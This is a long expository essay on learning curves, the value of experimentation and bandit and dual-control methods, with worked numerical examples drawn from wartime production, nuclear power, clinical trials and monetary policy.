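Steady growth is the usual case. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, with series of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data up to a series of past dates and compared its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind. They also found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the economist Devendra Sahal had earlier shown that the two laws coincide under that condition. A formula combining experience and time fitted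 past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the main comparison. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again did only slightly better, and when one law overshot, the other usually did too.

Someone who only needs a forecast and expects growth to continue can use either law, but a decision-maker who wants to know what one more step would teach her needs to know which law is true.

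The economist William Nordhaus raised a further difficulty, which is that causation may run the other way. A fall in cost lets producers lower their prices, customers buy more, and cumulative output rises as a result. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014) he warns against building learning curves into climate policy models without allowing for this. Let a be the rate at which cost would fall without any learning, d the rate at which demand would grow at constant prices, and ε the percentage by which sales rise when price falls by 1%. All the growth rates are continuously compounded. If price equals cost, then an analyst who explains cost by cumulative output alone will estimate

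estimated b = (a + bd) / (d + εa)

Suppose that experience does not lower costs, so the true b is zero. Let a be 0.084, d be 0.178 and ε be 1. Output then grows by 30% a year, partly because the product is getting cheaper, and the estimated b is 0.084/0.262, or 0.32. An analyst would therefore estimate a learning rate of 20% when the true rate is zero.

### Evidence from wartime production

To tell the laws apart, researchers need output that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost, as it did in the Second World War. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and factories made what the military needed. An Army review board remarked in 1943 that "a war cannot be run like an industry". Orders later levelled off or shrank, so output no longer rose steadily with time.

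In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) assembled three sets of wartime American data. For many of the series, they could compare changes from month to month. If cumulative output grows by the same percentage every month, the effect of experience can't be distinguished from a constant monthly trend. But if it grows by 40% in one month and 3% in another, any effect of experience should produce a larger fall in cost in the first month. Production could vary widely within a year. Ford, for example, began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, was turning out 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car fell more or less continuously over that time.

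A simple fit of labour hours to cumulative output gives a learning rate of 20%, the same as Wright's. I converted the rates in the table from their coefficients, which they estimated while allowing for a time trend.

| Data | What it measures | Learning rate | Share of the fall in cost due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series, mostly aircraft | Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Unit cost at two dates | 4% | 60% |
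| Price indices for branches of the War Department | Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore contributed about equally on average, and the published version of *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) keeps that conclusion. The labour figures are the most reliable of the three. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears once the model gives each branch its own time trend, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original figure. Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Under any guess they consider plausible, the time trend accounts for no more than about 70% of the fall.

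Some closer studies of single products attribute less of the gain in productivity to experience. The economist Peter Thompson found that most of the gains in labour productivity among Liberty ship builders came from additional equipment, though earlier researchers had attributed them to learning. Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber stopped growing when production slowed, so he rejected cumulative output as the cause of the growth. Lafond and colleagues reply that his finding does not hold across their data. But they had no monthly figures on research, which grew quickly during the war, and they do not claim to know whether workers, managers or engineers produced the effect they measured. Their result is also a weaker guide to industries that replace their products every few years, because the factories they studied mostly made fixed designs.

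The time trend includes every reduction in a product's cost that did not depend on how many units of it had been made, such as reductions from research or from experience with other goods. A manufacturer who had waited until 1945 would have benefited from some of these reductions only because other factories had kept producing in the meantime.

### When costs rise with experience

Nuclear power is the best-known case of costs rising as builders gain experience. In *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler found that the real cost of each unit of capacity rose over France's reactor programme, and called this negative learning by doing. Costs rose even though France built its reactors in long series to a few standard designs, mostly under one state utility, which should have been ideal for learning. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*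 (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus disputed how general the pattern was. They found steep increases in the United States, milder ones in many other countries, and declines in some places, including South Korea. Benkard lists nuclear plants among the industries with documented learning.

Costs can rise even while builders learn, if something else pushes costs up faster. Suppose reactor builders cut cost by 20% with each doubling of experience, experience doubles every four years, and new requirements add 12% a year. Cost then rises 26% with each doubling (1.12^4 × 0.8 = 1.26), and on a simple experience curve, builders would appear to be getting steadily worse. To isolate the effect of learning, an analyst would compare successive reactors of the same design, built by the same firm under the same rules.

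That defence of the builders is only partly convincing. Some requirements came from outside, but the industry itself chose larger and more complicated designs, and buyers had to pay for them either way. Other requirements followed accidents, such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which American regulators demanded changes that made plants more expensive. People had learned something important by operating reactors, but because the changes raised costs, this looks like a failure to learn in the cost figures.

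Recent work on space launch has produced a curve much closer to Wright's. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 1% increase in the cumulative payload capacity sent to space has gone with a 0.34% fall in launch cost per kilogram, or 21% per doubling. The fit since the turn of the century is very close (an R² of 0.95). But the curve runs across different generations of rocket and changes in the launch market, so it describes the industry's progress and is weak evidence of what a company learns by flying the same rocket again. Nordhaus's problem also remains despite the close fit, because cheaper launches attract more payload.

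### Checking a claim to have learned by doing

When someone says "we learn by doing", the first question is what has improved. Labour hours can fall because a firm bought machines or sent work to subcontractors, so total cost is a better measure. Neither is much use for judging safety. A plant can halve its labour hours without learning anything about a fault that appears once in ten thousand flights. To know whether experience is making the product safer, the plant needs a record of faults, near misses and repairs.

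She should then check what happened to cost when output departed from its trend. If production never paused or surged, the figures probably fit any split between experience and time, and she should work out her decision at both extremes. If experience explains the whole decline, with a 20% learning rate, quadrupling cumulative output would lower cost by 36%, but if time explains it all, the extra output would not lower cost. If a step is worth taking only under the first assumption, the case for it depends on a belief that the record can't support.

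Research can mislead her in the same way, since firms tend to do more of it as they produce more. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of the chemical industry in which cost followed experience most closely for products that had their own research projects. They also cite Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found that some technologies improved a lot before anyone sold them. In such cases, developers might have learned much of what they needed in a laboratory, without exposing the public to the product.

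Whether experience carries over to a different product is often the hardest thing to establish. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied seven generations of memory chip and found that experience passed from one generation to the next in only two. Benkard regards his 70% figure as an upper limit on what would carry over between two different aircraft, because the two versions he studied had so much in common. If only 20% carried over, his learning curve implies that the first unit of the new product would take 2.8 times as much labour as the next unit of the old one, which is the amount a manager would budget for after assuming that everything carried over.

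## Pricing one risky trial: bandit problems

Once a decider can estimate roughly how quickly she will learn from trials, she can work out whether the next one is worth its expected loss. Researchers usually study this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, whose payout rates she doesn't know. At each turn she plays one machine, keeps whatever it pays, and learns about that machine only. A shop testing several prices and the doctor with an untried treatment are in the same position.

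Mathematicians long thought the general problem hopeless. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) repeat Peter Whittle's story about a well-known colleague who, when asked what he would say if somebody had solved it, replied that it wasn't the sort of problem that could be solved. The problem is difficult because the best choice seems to depend on every option's record at once. With ten options and 100 possible records for each, the decider would need a plan for 10²⁰ combinations. In 1974 John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed that she needs only 1,000 numbers, one for each possible record of each option.

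### The Gittins index

That number is the option's Gittins index. To find it, imagine that the decider has one risky option and one alternative that pays a fixed sum every period. She can play the risky option for as long as she likes and then switch to the fixed payment. If the payment is high she takes it at once, and if it is low she tries the risky option first. The index is the payment at which she is indifferent. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, give the formula, which in words is

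index = the largest value, over all stopping rules, of (expected discounted payoff before stopping) / (expected discounted time before stopping)

A stopping rule specifies when to give up the option, based on its results so far. In discounted time, the first period counts as 1, the second as β, the third as β², and so on, where β is the discount factor.

Take an option that nobody has tried, which either succeeds and pays 1 or fails and pays nothing. The decider has a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and β is 0.9. If she plays once and stops, the ratio is 0.50, the option's mean. Suppose instead that she plays until the first failure. The chance that the first t plays all succeed is 1/(t + 1), so

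expected discounted time = 1 + 0.9/2 + 0.9²/3 + … = 2.56

expected discounted payoff = 1/2 + 0.9/3 + 0.9²/4 + … = 1.73

The ratio is now 0.68. The best rule also continues after a first failure if two or more successes came before it, which raises the index to 0.703. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes such values by guessing a fixed payment, working backwards from a distant period to see whether the risky option is still worth playing, and narrowing the guess. His program found the indices for 5,151 different records in just over four minutes, although the method has a reputation for being impractical.

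So the decider should try this option even if she could get a sure 0.70 instead. If the first play fails, the mean drops to 0.33 and the index to 0.50, and she should take the sure payment from then on. One success and one failure bring the mean back to 0.50, but the index is only 0.63, because she has less left to discover. The index of the untried option also rises with patience, from 0.62 when β is 0.75 to 0.87 when β is 0.99.

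Comparing indices solves the whole problem because the options she isn't using stay as they are. Putting one off delays its payoffs but doesn't change them. Suppose she intends to play option A for one spell and option B for another, and has only to settle the order. Let R be the discounted payoff of a spell that starts now, and w the weight that remains on payoffs after the spell ends. Playing A first gives R_A + w_A × R_B, and playing B first gives R_B + w_B × R_A. A should go first if

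R_A / (1 − w_A) > R_B / (1 − w_B)

The discounted length of a spell is (1 − w)/(1 − β), so apart from a common factor, each side is payoff divided by discounted time, which is the ratio in the index formula. A full proof must allow for spells whose length depends on their results, but Gittins's own argument also swapped the order of play.

The index can rank trials differently from the obvious measure, which is how much each would add if it were the last one. Scully and Terenin give an example in which the decider has 10 in hand and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. The first contains 14 with probability one half, the second contains 18 with probability one fifth, and otherwise they are empty. She may open both, but she keeps only the largest prize, counting the 10 she already has. If she could open just one, the first would add 1 on average and the second 0.6. Since she can open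 both, she does better to start with the second, which leaves her with 11.4 on average rather than 11.3. Opening the box with the higher index first gives this order without comparing whole plans. A box's index is the sum in hand at which opening it would add nothing on average, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second.

### The cutoff belief

When a risky option is either good or bad, the decider can express the same calculation as a cutoff belief, the lowest probability of success at which one more trial is still worth making. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) model several experimenters who can learn from one another. The model gives a simple cutoff when there is only one experimenter.

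A safe option pays s a year. A risky option is either good or bad. A good one pays out at random times, λ times a year on average, and its payments average g a year in total, which is more than s. A bad one never pays, so a single payment would prove that the risky option is good. The decider thinks it is good with probability p, and she discounts the future at a rate r.

Suppose she tries the risky option for a short time dt. She gives up s dt and expects pg dt in return, so her expected loss is (s − pg)dt. With probability pλ dt a payment arrives. She will then use the option for ever and gain g − s a year, which is worth (g − s)/r today. If no payment arrives, her probability falls slightly below the cutoff and she returns to the safe option. At the cutoff, the loss and the expected gain are equal:

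s − pg = pλ(g − s)/r

Solving for p gives

cutoff belief = rs / [rg + λ(g − s)]

With s = 1, g = 2, r = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Someone who ignores learning compares pg with s and stops at s/g = 0.50.

As long as no payment comes, the odds that the option is good shrink in proportion to e^(−λt). Acemoglu and Lensman used the same equation for a disaster that fails to arrive, but here the decider learns only while using the option. If she starts at 50%, her probability falls to 25% after 5.5 years of trying without a payment. At the outset, she expects each option to pay 1 a year, but trying the risky one and giving it up if necessary is worth 11.9, against 10 for taking the safe one forever.

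How long she should persist depends on how fast a good option would reveal itself. The table keeps g at 2, so a higher λ means smaller, more frequent payments.

| Payments a year if the option is good (λ) | Cutoff belief | Longest trial, starting from 50% | Chance of giving up a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 8.1 years | 67% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 5.5 years | 33% |
| 1 | 8% | 2.4 years | 9% |

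A slow teacher is worth following only if the option already looks promising, and even then the trial takes longer and misses more often.

The doctor's cutoff takes more work, because a good treatment sometimes fails and a bad one sometimes cures. Suppose again that each patient counts 5% less than the one before. Let x be the average weight on the first patient to arrive after failures have gone one ahead of cures. If q is the treatment's failure rate, x satisfies

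x = 0.95 × [q + (1 − q)x²]

which gives 0.230 for the good treatment and 0.921 for the bad one. The good treatment gains 0.2 cures per patient over the standard, and the bad one loses 0.4. If the doctor begins with probability p and stops when failures lead by one, her expected gain is therefore

[0.2p(1 − 0.230) − 0.4(1 − p)(1 − 0.921)] / 0.05

This is zero when p is 17%. The treatment looks better than the standard only when p is above two-thirds, so a doctor who values learning should keep trying it at probabilities that would seem far too low to one who doesn't. If she starts with p at 50%, she should stop when failures outnumber cures by two, which lowers p to 6%. That plan is worth 1.29 expected cures. If she based the whole decision on the first patient's result, as in the original example, she would gain about half as much.

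### Giving up on a good option

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, found that a seller choosing between two prices may never learn which is better, even when following the best policy. If a few early customers refuse the better price, the seller may drop it and so never see the sales that would correct the mistake. Economists call this incomplete learning. Two shops with identical customers could charge different prices forever, even though both responded correctly to their own early sales.

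If a treatment cures 80% of patients, the doctor has a one in 16 chance of abandoning it for good, because she stops using it once failures outnumber cures by two. If each patient counted only 1% less than the one before, her cutoff would fall to 4%, she would wait until failures led by three, and the chance would be one in 64. Greater patience makes the mistake rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Jacko points out that this result depends on discounting, since Frank Kelly proved in 1981 that the version of the index rule for undiscounted payoffs does learn completely.

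Giving up is still the right choice on the evidence she has. When her probability is 6%, one abandoned treatment in 17 is good, but she can't tell which, and trying all 17 again would lose more cures than it gained. Anyone judging her later should remember that an abandoned option isn't necessarily a failed one. In the model with random payments and a cutoff of 25%, a quarter of abandoned options are good. A new decider may have good reason to try one again if she can observe it better or if more people would benefit.

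### Rules judged by regret

The index requires a prior and a discount factor, and the decider may not be able to defend either. Researchers in another tradition judge a rule by its regret, the expected shortfall compared with choosing the best option every time. Each inferior option adds to regret the gap between its mean and the best option's mean, multiplied by the expected number of times the rule chooses it.

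Robbins's 1952 rule makes average regret vanish in the long run, but according to Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, nobody knew how small total regret could be until he and Tze Leung Lai found a lower bound in 1985. The bound applies to any rule that does reasonably well whatever the true payoffs are. In the form that *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016) gives, such a rule must, over a large number of trials T, choose an inferior option about

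ln T / D

times or more. D is the relative entropy, which measures how easily results from the inferior option can be told apart from those of the best. For success rates of p and q, with q the higher, it is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 50%, and the doctor doesn't know which is which. D is then 0.0204. Among 10,000 patients, she must give the worse treatment to about 451, at an expected loss of 45 cures. Among a million, she must give it to about 677, only 50% more for a hundred times as many patients, because she needs fewer and fewer new trials to guard against having been misled. If the worse treatment cured only 20%, about 28 trials of it among 10,000 patients would be enough.

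The bound is a poor guide to short experiments. For 100 patients, the same formula gives 226 trials of the worse treatment. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) shows that, with K options and T trials, the bound describes the performance of one standard rule only when the gap between the best and the next best option is well above √(K ln T / T) standard deviations of a single result. For two treatments, this threshold is about two percentage points of cure rate with 10,000 patients but about 15 with 100, so the bound is of little use in the smaller trial if the cure rates differ by ten points.

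Upper-confidence-bound rules come close to the minimum by treating each option as if it were as good as its record plausibly allows. Lai and Robbins introduced the idea, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) credits Peter Auer and his colleagues with the version most people now learn first. After trying every option once, the decider computes for each

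average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of trials of all options and n the number of trials of this one, and she chooses the highest. Suppose that after 100 patients treatment A has cured 60% of 80, and treatment B 50% of 20. A scores 0.60 + 0.34 and B scores 0.50 + 0.68, so B gets the next patient. If B's average stayed at 50%, the rule would go on choosing it until it had had about 48 patients. An option that deserves its high score pays well, and one that doesn't soon loses it. The simple formula explores more than it needs to, and later refinements reach the Lai–Robbins minimum.

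Thompson sampling turns Thompson's proposal of the 1930s into a procedure. The decider draws one possible success rate at random from her posterior for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw. Her probability of choosing each option therefore equals her probability that it is the best. In the original example, a doctor who thought the new treatment 20% likely to be good would give it to one patient in five. At 6%, where a doctor following the index would stop using it for ever, she would still give it to one in 17. She keeps exposing a few patients to a treatment that is probably bad, but if it is good, she will eventually find out. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) proves that for two options, the regret of Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of trials.

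Biostatisticians often use a more cautious version of Thompson's rule, described in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*. They start the trial with equal shares and give the posterior more influence as patients accumulate, though always less than Thompson's rule gives it. Near the end of such a trial, a treatment with a 6% chance of being the best would still go to about 20% of new patients.

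### Choosing among the rules

The index is the best choice for a decider who trusts her prior, has a constant discount factor, and sees each result before she chooses again. But it maximises the average payoff over her prior, and Jacko shows that other designs cure more patients for some true cure rates. A company that tests thousands of web pages and has no view about any of them has little use for an exact prior, and would do better with a rule that keeps regret small whatever the true payoffs are.

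Thompson sampling has an advantage when results come late. If 50 patients must start treatment before the doctor sees another outcome, an index rule or an upper confidence bound will assign all 50 to the same treatment unless she modifies it, while Thompson sampling will divide them among the treatments.

The choice between the Gittins index and an upper confidence bound matters less for patient deciders than their separate histories suggest. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves that when payoffs follow a normal distribution and the discount factor approaches 1, the index becomes an upper confidence bound. In this limit, the index is the posterior percentile that matches the discount factor, such as the 99th percentile for a factor of 0.99. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for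 Multi-Armed Bandits*, recalculates the index for a fixed number of remaining trials and proves that its regret is close to the minimum. In his experiments, one version of it outperformed both of the other rules.

Clinical trials inspired bandit models but have made little use of them. *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials* reports that its authors knew of no trial that had used one. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013), in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, give loss of statistical power as a major reason. With the earlier figures, a trial of 10,000 patients that gives 451 of them the worse treatment loses 45 cures, where equal groups would lose 500. But its estimate of the difference between the treatments has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points instead of 1.0, because one group is so small.

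That loss of precision matters if the doctor has to convince anyone else. A trial of a breathing treatment for newborn babies used a rule that favoured whichever treatment was doing better, and the groups ended up so unequal that people disagreed sharply about how to interpret the results. Someone who is only guiding her own later choices can accept such an imbalance more easily than someone who needs a regulator's approval.

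### Testing the assumptions

The index theorem holds exactly only for a narrow class of problems. Scully and Terenin argue that comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent sure one often works well outside that class, even where nobody can compute the best policy. A decider should still check what she would lose by relying on this comparison.

The index rule requires the options to be independent, so that results from one reveal nothing about another. In the model with random payments, suppose the risky option has a 20% chance of being good, just below the cutoff. A smaller version of it always pays 0.9 a year, less than the safe option's 1, but using it for a year would show whether the full version is good. Taken separately, neither version is worth trying, so a decider who compares indices will stay with the safe option. But a year with the small version loses only about 0.1 and gives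 a one in five chance of an extra 1 a year afterwards, which is worth 1.8, so she should value the two versions together. For the same reason, a pilot project can be worthwhile even if it loses money and would never be worth continuing for its own sake.

The theorem requires that an option's payoffs not change while it is out of use. They may change through use, so the theorem covers a factory whose costs fall as it produces, but not one that loses know-how while idle, as Lockheed did. The rule for giving up is affected most. Suppose the doctor has abandoned the new treatment at 6%, but with each later patient there is a 1% chance that the manufacturer has changed it, making it again equally likely to be good or bad. Her probability that it is good then drifts back towards one half and reaches 17% after 29 patients. She should try it again at about that point, though the exact cutoff would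 move because a good treatment could now also become a bad one. Whittle devised an index for options that change while out of use, and Edwards notes that it often performs strongly even where it isn't optimal.

A prior that is too pessimistic can do more harm than one that is too optimistic. Suppose an even prior is correct. If the treatment is bad, a doctor who starts at 90% will give it to about five patients on average before the results persuade her to stop, instead of the 3.3 she would have treated from an even prior, and the extra treatments lose 0.7 cures. A doctor who starts at 10% is below the cutoff and never tries the treatment, so she gets no evidence that could correct her. If the treatment is good, she loses 4 cures in all after discounting.

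A prior can also exclude the truth. The doctor allows only for cure rates of 80% and 20%. If the real rate is 55%, below the standard treatment's 60%, there is about a one in three chance that failures never outnumber cures by two. She then uses the worse treatment forever and becomes more and more certain that it cures 80% of patients. She should regularly compare that belief with her own records, which would expose the error. A prior that covered every cure rate would have avoided the error.

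Finally, the decider must be able to survive her losses, because every rule described here favours options she knows little about. Suppose that in the model with random payments, a bad option also has a 5% chance each year of destroying everything, including the safe income. The cutoff then rises from 25% to 33%, and it should be higher still if the loss would extend beyond her own income.

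## Choosing how large a trial to make: dual control

The bandit rules help a decider choose which option to try next, but many risky steps also come in different sizes. A doctor chooses a dose, and a central bank decides how far to move its interest rate. Feldbaum (1960) opened a four-part series on such problems with *Dual control theory. I*. He called them dual control because each action steers the system and also reveals how it works. A larger action usually reveals more, but it does more damage if the decider has misjudged its effect. According to *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023), engineers were describing what people now call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

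### Caution and probing

Suppose a doctor wants a drug to lower a patient's blood pressure by one unit (ten points, say). After a month on dose x, the fall is

y = bx + e

where b is the drug's effect on this patient and e is noise, the ups and downs that would have happened anyway. The doctor doesn't know b. Her prior for it is normal, with mean m = 1 and variance v = 1, and the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance σ² = 1. Her loss is (y − 1)², because too small a fall leaves the patient at risk and too large a fall makes him faint.

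The simplest approach is certainty equivalence, which means acting as though the best estimate were exactly right. If b were 1, the right dose would be 1. But the expected loss is

(mx − 1)² + vx² + σ²

and at a dose of 1 this comes to 0 + 1 + 1, or 2. Certainty equivalence ignores the middle term, which grows with the dose because the dose multiplies whatever error she has made about b. The dose that minimises the whole expression is m/(m² + v), or 0.5, with an expected loss of 1.5. Acting more weakly because the effect is uncertain is called caution. Economists associate it with William Brainard, who argued in 1967 that policymakers who are unsure how strongly their policies work should do less.

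The two doses also teach different amounts. After a month, the variance of her belief about b is

1 / (1/v + x²/σ²)

which is 0.8 after a dose of 0.5 and 0.5 after a dose of 1. The larger dose leaves her knowing more, at an extra immediate loss of 0.5. Probing means acting more strongly than caution recommends in order to learn. A doctor who ignores her uncertainty gets much of the same information by accident.

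Probing would be pointless if the doctor learned the same amount from every dose. Suppose she knew that each unit of the drug lowers pressure by one unit, but not where the patient's pressure would settle without it. She could learn that number equally well from any dose, so she could safely act on her best estimate. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points to another way actions can affect learning, by changing how noisy the measurements are. An engineer might run a machine at an inefficient speed because her instruments are more accurate at that speed.

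### What a later decision adds

If the doctor will choose only one dose, she should choose 0.5. Now suppose that she'll see the first month's reading and then set the dose for a second month. Let m′ and v′ be the mean and variance of her belief by then. She will again be cautious, and her expected loss in the second month will be

σ² + v′/(m′² + v′)

Before the reading, m′ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1 − v′. Averaging over it gives an expected second-month loss of 1.487 after a first dose of 0.5, and 1.420 after a first dose of 1. The larger dose lowers the expected loss by 0.067 in the second month but raises it by 0.5 in the first. The best first dose is 0.52.

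The cautious dose gives her very little useful information. If she had learned nothing, the second month's expected loss would have been 1.5, and the reading reduces that loss by only 0.013. About two times in three, it will lead her to a second dose between 0.50 and 0.56. A strong response means the patient needs less of the drug, while a weak one makes her doubt whether the drug works well enough to justify a larger dose, so neither result changes her dose much.

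Probing becomes worthwhile when more depends on the later choice. Suppose the patient will take the second dose for ten months before the doctor can change it, so the second loss counts ten times. The table compares other first doses with the cautious one.

| First dose | Extra loss in the first month | Variance left | Saving over the next ten months | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
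| 0.88 (the best) | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 1.40 | −0.60 |

A dose of 1 is better than a dose of 0.5 only if the second decision counts at least seven and a half times as much as the first. If it counts more than about 13 times as much, the best first dose is above 1, so the doctor should give more than she would if she were sure of her estimate. *Central Bank Learning and Monetary Policy* finds that in its model, the best policy always lies between the cautious and the certainty-equivalent ones, but the dosing example shows that this isn't true in general.

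Even with ten months at stake, the best first dose reduces the total loss by only about 4%, not counting the loss from noise that no dose could remove. In 1972, Edward Prescott studied the problem of a single unknown effect and found little difference between the best policy and one that ignores the value of learning, unless the decision-maker was extremely uncertain.

### Why people approximate

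With more than two decisions, the doctor also learns something from the second dose that helps her choose the third, and so on. Dynamic programming, the standard method for such problems, works backwards from the last decision to find the best action for every state she might face. The state has to include her beliefs, because the best dose for a patient with a given blood pressure may depend on what she has learned about him.

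Her belief about one unknown effect consists of two numbers, a mean and a variance. A normal belief about k unknowns consists of k means and k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances. Ten unknowns need 65 numbers, and allowing only ten possible values for each number would give 10⁶⁵ states. In *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*, the economist Volker Wieland solved a problem with two unknowns, which needs five numbers, and one version took 15 days on his 1990s workstation. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) notes that some engineers have called the best policy "impossible" to calculate for real processes.

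Engineers therefore use approximations. The crudest is a fixed probing signal, which adds a planned variation to what the controller would otherwise do. If the doctor alternated doses of 0.3 and 0.7, her expected loss would rise by 0.08 a month. The signal is easy to design, but it continues after she has learned all she needs.

With limited lookahead, the decider plans as though learning will stop after the next few steps. The two-dose calculation is the shortest version. Limited lookahead works well if those steps resemble later ones, but it leads her to undervalue lessons that she can use only much later.

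She can also favor actions that reduce uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of the expected reduction in variance from each action's expected loss. The multiple is hard to choose. To reach the best first dose, she would need about 0.14 when the second decision counts once and about 2.7 when it counts ten times. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) avoids this tuning with a controller that calculates how its probing will affect later performance, although this requires more computation.

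*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) restricts how far a controller can go to gain information. It builds on model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. The controller calculates a plan that keeps the system within its limits, then looks for the most informative inputs that keep the system inside a band around that plan. The paper proves that if these deviations from the plan are small enough, the controller can always find a new plan that keeps the system within its limits.

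Dual control is sometimes unnecessary. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a proof that, for a standard class of systems, certainty equivalence comes close to the lowest possible regret once uncertainty is small enough for the resulting controller to keep the system stable. The paper recommends exploring mainly to reduce the particular uncertainties that prevent certainty equivalence from performing this well.

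### How caution can shut off learning

Suppose a more pessimistic doctor has a prior with mean 0.1 and variance 1. The cautious formula gives her a dose of 0.1/1.01, or 0.099. Information about b grows with the square of the dose, so at that dose she would need 102 months to learn as much as she would from one month at a dose of 1. After one month, the variance of her belief has fallen only from 1 to 0.99. Such weak data give her little reason to raise the dose, so if the true effect is 1, which is quite plausible under her prior, the patient goes on getting a tenth of the benefit he could have had.

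She would still learn eventually, because she gets some information from every dose above zero. When the decider has more than one unknown, learning can stop completely. In an example of Wieland's, she chooses x, wants y to be 0, and knows that, apart from noise, either y = 4 − x or y = −1 + x. The right action is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. If she thinks the two equally likely, the best action for the current period alone is 2.5. But at 2.5 both equations give y = 1.5, so no result can help her tell which is true. She will miss her target by 1.5 on average, as she expected, and choose 2.5 again.

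If she chose 4 instead, her expected squared miss would rise from 2.25 to 4.5 for one period, but the two equations would then predict 0 and 3. With noise of variance 1, she could identify the right equation from a single result 93% of the time. Acting on that result would reduce her expected squared miss to about 0.6 a period, so the total reduction would exceed the initial increase within two more periods.

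David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer proved in 1988 that a learner's beliefs and actions converge under quite general conditions, but the beliefs may end up false. As the actions converge, they vary less and produce less of the evidence that could reveal a mistake. Learning can therefore remain incomplete, as it does for Rothschild's seller, except that this learner never stops using the policy she is wrong about.

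To find out how often this happens, Wieland simulated 1,000 histories in which the decider knew neither the slope nor the starting level of the relationship. After 20 periods, 11% of passive learners were still more than one unit away from the right action, which was 4, compared with 0.8% of patient learners who experimented optimally. The experimenters' discounted losses were also 31% lower on average. When large actions carried their own penalty, 38% of passive learners were still far off after 20 periods and 25% after 40, compared with about 3% of those who experimented. These figures come from a 1996 working paper, which Wieland published as a journal article in 2000. They depend on the prior and true values he chose, though he reports similar patterns over a wide range of other values.

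### Experiments by central banks

A central bank faces both difficulties because it doesn't know exactly how its policy affects inflation and learns partly from the results of its own decisions. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, imagine a policymaker in the early 1960s choosing between two accounts of the American economy. In one, higher inflation lowers unemployment. In the other, only unexpected inflation does, so the policymaker gains nothing by planning for more of it. The accounts fitted the data about equally well but implied very different policies.

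Cogley, Colacito and Sargent compare an active learner with a passive one, who chooses each policy as though current beliefs will never change. The gain from deliberate experimentation was at most about 0.5% of the total loss. In the published version (2007), they explain that random shocks already provided plenty of unintentional experiments. In their model, inflation typically differs from what the policymaker intended by about half a percentage point each quarter, and the policymaker can learn from those misses without adding to them.

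Svensson and Williams (2008), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty*, give two examples of an uncertain policymaker. In one, the policymaker is unsure how far inflation depends on expectations, and in the other, how strongly it responds to economic activity. They separate the effect of learning from the further effect of experimenting, and find the gains from experimenting "modest or even insignificant". Learning made results worse in both examples. The public learns along with the policymaker and reacts to what it finds, which can make the economy harder to stabilise. In one example, the best experimental policy was milder than the policy without experiments because it slowed the public's learning. The result may partly reflect their assumption that the public and the policymaker know exactly the same things. In models where people don't look ahead, they had generally found learning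 beneficial.

Wieland found larger gains because his passive learners got stuck when their own actions were the only source of variation, while Cogley and colleagues' policymaker had shocks to learn from and only two accounts to choose between. Which case is closer to a real central bank depends on how much the bank already knows. *Uncertainty and Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cacciatore, Matveev and Sekkel, 2022), a review of the research, concludes that the gains are typically small but could be larger after major structural change or an unprecedented shock, when past data are a poor guide. It suggests that during the recovery from the pandemic, central banks could cautiously test how far employment could rise, as long as people still trusted them to bring inflation back to target.

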